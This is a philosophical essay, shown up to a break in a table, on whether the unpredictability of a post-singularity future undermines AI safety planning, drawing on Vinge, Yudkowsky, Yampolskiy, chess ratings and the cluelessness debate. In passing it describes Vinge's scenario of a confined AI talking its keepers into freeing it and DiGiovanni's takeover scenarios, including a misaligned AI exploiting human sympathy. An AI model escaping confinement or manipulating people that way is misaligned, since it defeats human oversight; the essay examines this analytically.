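# Whether an Unpredictable Future After the Singularity Undermines Planning for AI Safety

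## The event horizon idea and four conclusions drawn from it

The technological singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes radical. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who did most to spread the idea, also claimed that people living before that point cannot predict what comes after it. This claim is now called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. The thesis seems to be a problem for people who work on AI safety, because they are trying to make the future after the singularity go well, and if the thesis is true, they cannot predict that future at all.

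A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines repeatedly design more intelligent ones. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He thought the first superintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A seed AI is an early system designed to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend.

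### Vinge's essay of 1993

In March 1993, Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993). Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that window remain.

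He saw four ways it could happen. Computers could "wake up" as superhuman minds, or large computer networks could wake up together with their users. The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human brain directly. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had been improving at a steady rate for decades.

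Vinge argues for radical change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that run those experiments faster still would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. They could also build even smarter machines in less time. Developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive within the next century. Vinge called this a singularity because people's old models of the world stop working there and "a new reality rules".

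The phrase people remember from Vinge, "an opaque wall across the future", comes from a passage about his own trade, science fiction. He reports that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, felt this wall. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into it soon. He wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

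He still made some guesses about what would happen after the singularity. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to one human insight. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and that they might copy and merge pieces of themselves. He listed human extinction among the possible results and suggested that others might be scarier.

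Vinge also held that nobody could prevent any of this, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His reason was competition, since a country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He did not expect controls to work either. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than the people holding it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so it would lose to them.

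### Where the black hole came from

The terms "event horizon" and "black hole" do not appear in the 1993 essay or in the slightly changed version published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The NASA version contains one image from physics, a shock wave. It compares the singularity, which moves closer as we accelerate, to the shock in a compressible flow. Vinge cut this image from the magazine version.

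Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole before he wrote the essay. In a 2012 interview with the podcast Geek's Guide to the Galaxy, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, he traced the term to a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He had told the audience that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". It occurred to him, probably while he was talking, that this was a little like a black hole, which lets out only a few types of information. He had earlier told the magazine Reason, in *Superhuman Imagination*, that the conference was AAAI '82, a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he published an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* that compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* records that he calls this piece his "first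 in-print fling at the Singularity".

Vinge also made this point by comparing humans with animals. In the 2012 interview, he said that Mark Twain, if brought to the present by a time machine, would catch up in a day or two, whereas nobody could ever explain our world to a goldfish. In a 1995 interview, online as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Unintelligible, unknowable and unimaginable do not mean quite the same thing as unpredictable, but Vinge uses such words interchangeably, and the debate about planning has mostly been about prediction.

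One early use of "event horizon" comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that "some would say" it is impossible to look past the singularity's "event horizon" and make sense of what lies beyond. He disagreed, because he thought humans have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life afterwards, though he admitted that he had found it hard to look beyond "this event horizon" when he finished his first book in the 1980s. The phrase later became associated with Vinge. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, David Orban uses it to sum up a conversation he had with Vinge in 2008 about the difficulty of writing stories set after the singularity.

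### Three schools

By then the word "singularity" had many meanings. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature and classed Vinge's as a "prediction horizon". He thought most uses fell into three groups, and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing this in 1998. The best-known version of the three-way split comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

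| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive, AI included. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
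| Event horizon | Humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that smart. The future after such minds exist is therefore absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can produce smarter minds, those minds can produce still smarter ones. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits. | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

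Yudkowsky illustrates the argument for the strong event horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. The general version of the argument appears on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you aren't one.

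Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because by then progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the old curve would be far too slow. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Saying that smarter minds will rapidly build even smarter ones is a prediction about a period that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

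He complained that people kept mashing the three schools into "Singularity paste". He agreed with Vinge about the word's history, writing that the event horizon thesis is its original meaning.

### From the thesis to advice

In his 2007 talk, part of a series on long-term thinking, Vinge himself took the further step from a claim about what people can know to a conclusion about planning. Right after the line about the flatworm, he said that this, almost by definition, "makes long-term thinking an impractical thing in a Singularity future". He spent the rest of the talk on futures without a singularity, where he thought planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

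Neither he nor Yudkowsky sets the reasoning out in full, but it goes something like this:

1. At some point people will create intelligence greater than human.
2. From then on, the decisions of those greater minds will settle what the world is like.
3. To predict the decisions of a smarter mind, you have to be at least as smart as it is.
4. So nobody alive today can predict what the world will be like after superintelligence. (This is the event horizon thesis.)
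5. Planning for a period is worthwhile only for people who can predict what that period will be like.
6. So it is not worthwhile for anyone today to plan for the world after superintelligence, and work on AI safety is planning of this kind.

Line 2 usually goes unstated, but the argument needs it. If a brilliant machine sat in a laboratory and nobody acted on its output, the world outside would be about as predictable as before. Line 5 moves from a claim about what we can know to advice about what to do.

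The list does not include the claim that the singularity is inevitable. People often confuse that claim with unpredictability, partly because Vinge held both. Inevitability is about whether the singularity will happen, and unpredictability is about what follows if it does. An event can have either property without the other: sunset is inevitable, yet everyone knows what comes after it, and a patient can turn down an experimental operation whose result no surgeon can foresee.

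Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable only if it was possible. In 1993 he allowed that Roger Penrose and John Searle, who argued against the possibility of machine minds, might be right. He also allowed that single neurons might do much more computing than most people assumed, which could have left the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Some years later he repeated the conditional in an interview with *Reason*, where he also said that disasters, above all nuclear war, could prevent the singularity.

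The black hole metaphor makes the two claims easy to confuse. An event horizon hides whatever is behind it, which is the feature the thesis borrows. But an event horizon is also a point of no return, and some writers mean that instead. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares the coming singularity to the pull of a black hole on matter speeding towards its event horizon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that AI was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun, so he also seems to mean the point of no return.

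People have drawn four quite different pieces of advice from line 4, and each of them needs something extra.

One conclusion is fatalism, the view that effort is pointless because the outcome does not depend on what we do. This argument relies on the singularity being inevitable as well as unpredictable. It holds that there is nothing left to try because nobody can stop the singularity or foresee how any action would affect its aftermath.

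Others conclude that AI development should go faster, a view called accelerationism. Accelerationists also need a reason to expect that the unpredictable future will be good, or at least better than delay. One possible reason is that smarter minds will be better judges than we are of what is worth doing.

A more cautious response is to wait. On this view, the ignorance is temporary because engineers will be able to study advanced systems once they exist, and until then safety research is guesswork about machines nobody has seen.

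The last conclusion is that people should shape the initial conditions while they can. If nobody will be able to steer after superintelligence arrives, people can influence what follows only through what they fix beforehand, above all the goals of the first systems. Vinge leaned this way too, remarking that even the largest avalanche has a small trigger. Someone who draws this conclusion can accept everything down to line 4 but has to reject line 5, and hold that a plan may be worth making even when the planner cannot describe the world it will lead to.

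## What can and cannot be predicted about a smarter mind

The event horizon thesis depends on the premise, in line 3 of the argument above, that to predict a smarter mind's decisions, you have to be at least as smart as it is. This is roughly true of exact decisions. But it doesn't follow that nobody can know anything useful about where those decisions will lead, and line 4 depends on that much stronger claim.

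### Yampolskiy's proof

The *Vinge's Principle* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, argues that IBM's programmers gave up the ability to predict Deep Blue's moves without a machine's help when they made it play better chess than they did. Anyone who could predict its moves could play just as well by making the same moves.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned the general version of this argument into a proof by contradiction. He argued that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

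How much this proves depends on his definition of unpredictability, which is our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even when we know its final goals. A system can easily count as unpredictable under this definition, because a forecaster who got one action in a thousand wrong would fail to be consistent.

The proof also covers only people who need their prediction in time to use it. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that a person with pencil and paper could work through every calculation Deep Blue performs and arrive at its exact moves, though this would take an extremely long time. And the proof fails for very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where everyone can learn perfect play, so no machine can surprise us by playing better.

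A smarter mind's individual decisions are often easy to guess. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, ran the chess program Rybka 3 over thousands of tournament games and counted how often the human players had chosen the program's favourite move. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated around 2700, among the best in the world, chose it 56.3% of the time. Players rated around 1600, an ordinary club level, still chose it 42.9% of the time. Choosing the same move isn't quite the same as predicting it, but a club player asked to guess the program's move would presumably name the one that looked best. Predicting a whole game is much harder. If we treat each choice as independent, which is a simplification, the club player's chance of matching forty moves in a row is about one in 500 trillion.

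The proof rules out predicting everything a superintelligence will do, but it doesn't rule out good guesses about some of its actions or about the eventual outcome. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible. He treats unpredictability as a matter of degree, measured by how far observers have to revise their beliefs after seeing what the system did. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. Nobody can work out the detailed behaviour of some of these automata without running them, but the two researchers predicted their large-scale behaviour by ignoring the small-scale detail.

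Yampolskiy, who wrote the proof, concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible, but that people can still work toward "Safer AI" because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions but still able to predict something about their results. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the smarter the agent, the less sure we are of its next action and the surer we are of the final outcome.

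Chess players have numbers for this. Under the Elo rating system, if one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap *d* | Stronger player's expected score | Ratio of the two players' expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 3 to 1 |
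| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Every extra 400 points of Elo rating difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The weaker player can calculate this ratio before the game without predicting any moves.

Regan and Haworth thought Rybka, at the setting they used, played at an Elo rating of about 2650 to 2700. Against a 2700 player its chances would be close to even, and against a 1600 player it would score more than 0.99 points per game on average. Between the 2700 player and the 1600 player, the share of moves on which the human matches Rybka drops by about 13 percentage points, while the result goes from highly uncertain to nearly certain.

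In statistical tests, weaker players seem to do somewhat better than the formula predicts, but the International Chess Federation still relies on it heavily. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), a player rated above 2650 now gains no points for beating someone rated more than 735 points lower, because the federation counts the win as fully expected.

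Deep Blue is a poor example of a program that can be predicted to win even when its moves can't be predicted. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3.5 to 2.5, as *Chess and Informatics* records. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of about 60 points, so Kasparov could foresee neither the moves nor the winner. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a better example, the modern chess program Stockfish 17, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can be sure that Stockfish would easily beat either of them without knowing how.

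You can expect Deep Blue to beat you at chess without knowing which moves it will make, even though the moves fully determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to each legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

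If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, because it ranked that move above the ones you liked. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it's probably a blunder, because the move was chosen at random. You know how Deep Blue selects its moves, and your list of likely moves doesn't contain that knowledge. You need it because, unlike a forecaster with unlimited computing power, you can't work out every continuation.

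### The forecast depends on the goal

Chess ratings predict results because we know the players are trying to win. If someone secretly altered Stockfish to search for the fastest way to lose, it would be as skilled as before, but predictions based on its rating would be wrong.

*Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012) answers the thesis it is named after by arguing that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we can't say how. That's correct, but we may not know its goals, and a forecast of the outcome can't be better than the forecast of the goal it relies on. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

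People have argued for some forecasts about a smarter mind from general facts about the world. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* explains that physics prevents any mind from predicting a pinball's path for long. Other arguments start from the economics of competing agents, or from the fact that energy and resources help with almost any goal. These arguments narrow the range of possible outcomes but don't show whether we would like the result.

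Even when people know the goal, they can misjudge the result if the conditions are unfamiliar. For decades, chess players thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. On 29 November 2025, nineteen players met in Jerusalem to test this against versions of the program Leela built for playing at a handicap. They were offered prize money for wins and draws. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it played without one of its rooks, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In earlier fast games with the same handicap, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty.

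*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a good case that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. As evidence, it offers an estimate that the chess program AlphaZero's rating would drop from about 3500 to about 1500 if it started without its queen. At that rating, a grandmaster should beat it easily. But the developers of Leela, another chess program, found that in fast games a human needs to be close to International Master strength, about 2400, to break even against their queen-odds version. The post may well be right about the winner, since a grandmaster with hours to think would probably still win, but it seems to have underrated the machine by hundreds of points, at least in fast chess. As in the previous example, people overrated their own advantage.

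The Jerusalem games also show how much a detail of what a program is set up to do can affect its results. Leela's search works as if the opponent is good enough to score 50% despite the handicap, so when the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows an early draw. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger players kept playing. As a result, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall.

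### A wall or a fog

In 1998, several writers who published comments on Vinge's idea challenged its claim about prediction. The economist Robin Hanson thought our view of the future fades into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than stopping at an "opaque wall". He accepted that the new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to predict.

Hanson also criticized the goldfish analogy. Vinge placed all creatures on one scale of intelligence, with each unable to understand those far above it. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can and already have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very unlike ours. He allowed that understanding the most capable new minds might take concepts nobody has yet developed, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.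 This seems right, but his argument is about understanding how a mind works, which is possible without knowing what that mind will do.

According to the physicist Michael Nielsen, you are making a prediction whenever you don't assign equal probabilities to all possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, people could reasonably give Bill Clinton a high probability of beating Bob Dole without being certain he would. By this standard, expected scores of 0.91 and 0.6 are both predictions. The strong event horizon claim then becomes very hard to believe, because it would mean that all possible futures after superintelligence are equally likely. Vinge himself didn't treat them as equally likely when he guessed at how superhuman minds would communicate.

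Nielsen also named the "Defeatist Hypothesis", the idea that anything the laws of physics allow will become possible, so there is no point in trying to predict. He replied that even if the first half is true, we don't know very well what the laws allow, and finding out would let us rule out some possibilities. He was much less hopeful about predicting politics, economics and social institutions, and wasn't sure anyone could say much about them. This is awkward for people in AI safety, who mostly care about that part.

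Years later, the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote that if a singularity is just a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market is a rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather. One of his readers correctly objected that markets and weather have plenty of predictable features, such as long-run growth in share prices. This makes Szabo's point more useful. If "unpredictable" means what it means for share prices, the thesis may well be true, but pension funds plan around that sort of unpredictability every day. If it means that we can say nothing at all, neither Vinge's analogies nor Yampolskiy's proof establishes the thesis.

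In his 1998 comment, Nick Bostrom took the unpredictability claim to mean that we can't know anything about the world after the singularity. If we believed that, he wrote, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could never anticipate how our present actions would affect the world after it. This is a fair statement of the fatalist's case, but accepting it would also leave us no reason to hurry, a conclusion most people who use the thesis would not like.

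Bostrom didn't accept that the future after the singularity is unpredictable. He thought the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, which would then shape the world, and he made this part of what he called the track hypothesis. He also separated predicting from imagining. We might know that a superintelligence would fill the universe with pleasure and still have no idea what those pleasures would feel like. Vinge could therefore be right that later events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, without this affecting planning.

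### When a plan is worth its cost

According to line 5 of the argument, planning for a period makes sense only if you can predict what it will be like, but ordinary decision theory requires less than that.

Let *p* be the probability of a good outcome if you do nothing, and *q* the probability if you carry out the plan. Let *V* be how much better the good outcome is than the bad one, and *C* the cost of the plan, including whatever else you could have done with the money. Set the value of the bad outcome at zero. Doing nothing is then worth *pV*, and the plan is worth *qV* − *C*. The plan is better when *qV* − *C* is greater than *pV*, or in other words when

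(q − p) × V > C

Let *p* be the probability of a good outcome. Under the difference-making condition, an action is worth taking if the change it makes to *p*, multiplied by the value at stake, is greater than the value given up by acting. You have to be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones and estimate the change in *p*, but you don't need to know *p* itself or describe either outcome in detail.

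Suppose a government is considering a $200 million programme to test advanced AI systems before release. It values a good outcome at $10 trillion more than a bad one, a deliberately low figure that is less than a tenth of one year's world output. Dividing $200 million by $10 trillion shows that the programme pays for itself if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.002 percentage points. If officials expect it to raise the chance by 0.01 points, the expected benefit is $1 billion, or five times the cost. This benefit is the same whether the chance rises from 60% to 60.01% or from 10% to 10.01%.

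The officials will not be sure of the programme's effect. Suppose they think it has a 50% chance of helping by 0.02 points, a 30% chance of doing nothing, and a 20% chance of doing harm by 0.01 points. The expected change is then a gain of 0.008 points, which is worth $800 million, and they should still go ahead. Now suppose they think it equally likely to help or to harm, and by the same amount. The expected change is zero, and they should keep the money. This second case is a numerical example of Bostrom's total unpredictability. An unknown future is not enough to produce it, because the officials must also have no idea whether their own action would help or harm.

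They might be in that position. Vinge worried about this when he wrote about the avalanche, adding that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". The condition is also easy to abuse. If you make *V* large enough, almost any project with a tiny positive effect will meet it, so the case for a project depends on the reasons for believing it has that effect.

People do have such reasons in the handicap games. Leela's developers estimate that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even when Leela gives up a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would break even when it gives up only a knight. By the Elo formula, the 2400 player would then score roughly 0.24 points per game with the knight handicap and 0.50 with the rook. The rook handicap roughly doubles that player's expected score, and people can know it is the better one to ask for without foreseeing any of Leela's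 moves.

### Options missing from our list

A defender of the strong thesis can still fairly object that chess is too easy an example. Nobody knows which move Stockfish will make, but anybody can list its possible moves, and a game can end in only three ways. We can't list every possible action and outcome in the world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them to form strategies we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them in advance.

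People in the eleventh century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution at all. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* describes the knowledge they lacked, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Their brains were the same as ours, so the gap is only one of knowledge. It would be strange if ours were the first generation without such gaps.

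This is a serious problem for Nielsen's approach, because you can't assign a probability to something you have never thought of. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post, which drew its lessons from chess, made the related point that if you go from noughts and crosses to chess to Go, and then to richer domains, you may expect many more surprises.

A smarter mind's unpredictability weakens some forecasts more than others. If it has options we have never thought of, we should be more confident that it will get what it wants, and less confident in any forecast that an obstacle will stop it, such as a locked room, a set of rules or having to play chess without a rook. An eleventh-century villager who knew nothing about compressors could have made a decent guess that rich people a thousand years later would keep their houses cool in summer, because she knew what people want in hot weather.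 Without knowing what they wanted, she would have had very little basis for a guess.

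## Whether ignorance of long-run effects cancels the value of a plan

A plan fails the difference-making condition if the planner thinks it equally likely to help or harm by the same amount. Some philosophers think we are in a similar position with almost everything we do, whether or not a singularity happens. They call this cluelessness, meaning that we can't tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. If they are right, an AI safety programme could have enormous effects on the far future, but its funders would have no reason to expect those effects to be good.

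### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman made the best-known case for this in 2000, in an argument against consequentialism, the theory that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* sets out his argument. Many of our most important acts affect who will exist later, and many trivial acts help to cause such acts. The people who come to exist do things in turn, as do their descendants, so the effects spread without limit, nobody can trace them, and the consequences we can foresee are only a tiny part of the total.

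In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines that you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you, and you each slightly delay other people. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does over a lifetime is partly a result of your stopping.

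The number of people affected grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade over time. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If you add up *n* independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of *n*. It is about 8 after a hundred effects and about 80 after ten thousand. The unforeseen effects therefore almost certainly outweigh the old lady's safe crossing, and you can't be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

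Greaves accepts all this but denies that it matters for decisions, because we choose by expected value. Helping the old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but for each story about how that could happen, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does the same. If you give both stories the same probability, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because she crosses safely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

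Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the covers, you could give "red" a probability of one half, since the book is either red or not, or a much lower one, since there are many colours. Greaves replies that this only shows the principle needs limits, and that we already rely on limited versions of it, for example when we interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and harder cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. But if we are clueless about the long-run effects of even crossing the road, the problem is not specific to superintelligence.

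In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown also resists Lenman, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even though nobody can follow the effects of a single act. Another reply, a forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that distant consequences could matter a great deal even if we could not track them.

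Greaves's answer oddly implies that complete ignorance of the future after superintelligence is fairly easy to plan under, and easier than partial knowledge. If the event horizon thesis is right and we can predict nothing about that future, we have no more reason to expect our actions to help there than to harm. We can then leave those effects out of the comparison and choose by the effects that come before superintelligence. A safety plan would lose whatever value it had after that point but keep the rest, such as preventing an accident next year.

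### When the reasons don't mirror each other

Greaves calls the harder kind complex cluelessness, where you have some reasons to think the indirect effects of one option would tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and it's unclear how to weigh these reasons.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it saves young children's lives. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good. These arguments are about different things, such as resources and economic growth, so they don't cancel by symmetry.

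AI safety research has the same problem. Suppose a team finds a way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. An advanced system would then be less likely to pursue goals nobody wanted. But AI products would also become more useful, which would bring in investment, speed up the development of more capable systems and leave less time to solve the remaining problems. Nobody has equally good reason to worry about the opposite, that unreliable products attract more investment.

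Suppose the officials with the $200 million testing programme think its direct effect is to raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.03 percentage points. They also think it will speed up AI development, which will lower that chance by between 0.01 and 0.05 points, and they can't narrow this range. The net effect is then between a loss and a gain of 0.02 points. With $10 trillion at stake, as before, that is between a loss and a gain of $2 billion, before counting the programme's cost.

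This is different from an expected change of zero. If two options have exactly the same expected value, any small advantage should settle the choice between them. Suppose someone offers to pay the whole cost of the programme and add $1 million. If the expected change is exactly zero, the officials should accept. If it could be anywhere from −$2 billion to +$2 billion, the extra million makes almost no difference, and they still don't know whether to go ahead.

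Greaves points out that governments face the same problem when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, as do people choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children. Most of us make such decisions without feeling paralysed. She thinks the discomfort people feel about charity may be an overreaction, or may have another cause.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The officials could at least name the effects they were unsure about. In a series of posts, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we are in a worse position because of what he calls unawareness. Some possible outcomes haven't occurred to anyone, and we picture the others too vaguely to say how good they would be. For instance, "misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

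DiGiovanni worries about unforeseen consequences of our plans that would change our minds about whether the plans are good. This differs from the ignorance of the eleventh-century villager, who understood the goal but didn't know how someone would achieve it. His example in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, which may seem obviously kind, but a misaligned AI could use human sympathy to take over. There may be many more such considerations, and we can't treat the ones we have found as a fair sample, because we tend to find those that interest us or our friends.

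He proposes calculating a plan's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the gaps, which gives a set of numbers instead of one. One plan is better than another only if its expected value is higher in every case. He applies this to research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He supposes that the world could become locked into a state that lasts for a very long time, governed by the values of rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans, and he puts every other possibility into a fourth category. To find the value of the research, he multiplies the change in each category's probability by that category's value and adds the four results.

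In one of his calculations, the research lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a benevolent human future by 1 point. Most of the remaining point goes to the "other" category. If he gives the rogue future a value of 0.7 and the benevolent one a value of 2, the value of the research is +0.0058. If he lowers only the value of the benevolent future, to 0.2, the result is −0.0122. In other calculations the sign flips because the research increases the chance of a rogue AI future, perhaps by making companies complacent, or because it shifts probability towards the unknown fourth category.

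DiGiovanni admits that he made these numbers up, and he thinks this supports his point, since nobody has better ones. But they show only that the sign can flip if we allow ranges this wide. The first example works only if a future run by rogue AIs could be worth more than three times as much as one run by benevolent humans. That could be true if you care equally about every being in the universe, since we know little about what either the AIs or the humans would do, but many people would want a reason to take the possibility seriously. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think reasonable uncertainty about AI safety work is great enough to undermine the case for it.

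The argument is also much weaker when the goal is smaller. DiGiovanni aims it at people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and for all time. Someone who wants to stop AI from killing people in the next thirty years doesn't need to compare the values of distant civilizations, only to know whether their work makes a disaster more or less likely. That can also be hard to know, but it is a much more ordinary question.

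### Acting anyway

One reply is to make your best guess and act on it. Orthodox Bayesians think a rational person always has a precise probability for everything that matters to a decision, however poor the evidence. Once the officials settle on a number for how much harm faster AI development would do, they can calculate the expected value of the programme and the difficulty disappears. In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni objects that the number would be arbitrary, and that an arbitrary number can't give anyone a reason to prefer one plan to another. He agrees that the officials have to do something, but denies that this shows they have a reason for what they do.

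Defenders of precise numbers argue that doing without them can lose you money. Suppose you can't compare a safety grant with a health grant, even after someone adds $100 to the safety grant. You might then swap the safety grant plus $100 for the health grant, and later swap the health grant for the safety grant without the $100. You would have lost $100 through two trades that each seemed acceptable. DiGiovanni replies that this argument depends on the principle that you should make each choice without regard to your earlier ones, which he finds less plausible than his own premises. His reply seems good enough here, since someone who remembers giving up the extra $100 can refuse the second trade.

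He is less convincing against the claim that the effects we haven't thought of should cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness. He objects that whenever we discover a new effect, we should change our view of those still undiscovered, and that this breaks the symmetry. But expecting to change your mind, without knowing in which direction, is not by itself a reason to change it now. His stronger argument is that we have already discovered many such effects, so we no longer start from complete ignorance.

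Other philosophers accept that some beliefs are too vague for a single number and represent them with a set of probability assignments. They need a rule for choosing when the assignments rank the options differently. Greaves compares three such rules, and the table shows what each implies for the officials if the programme is better on some assignments and keeping the money is better on others.

| Rule | When an option is permissible | Verdict on the programme |
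|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other option is better on every assignment | Funding it and keeping the money are both permissible |
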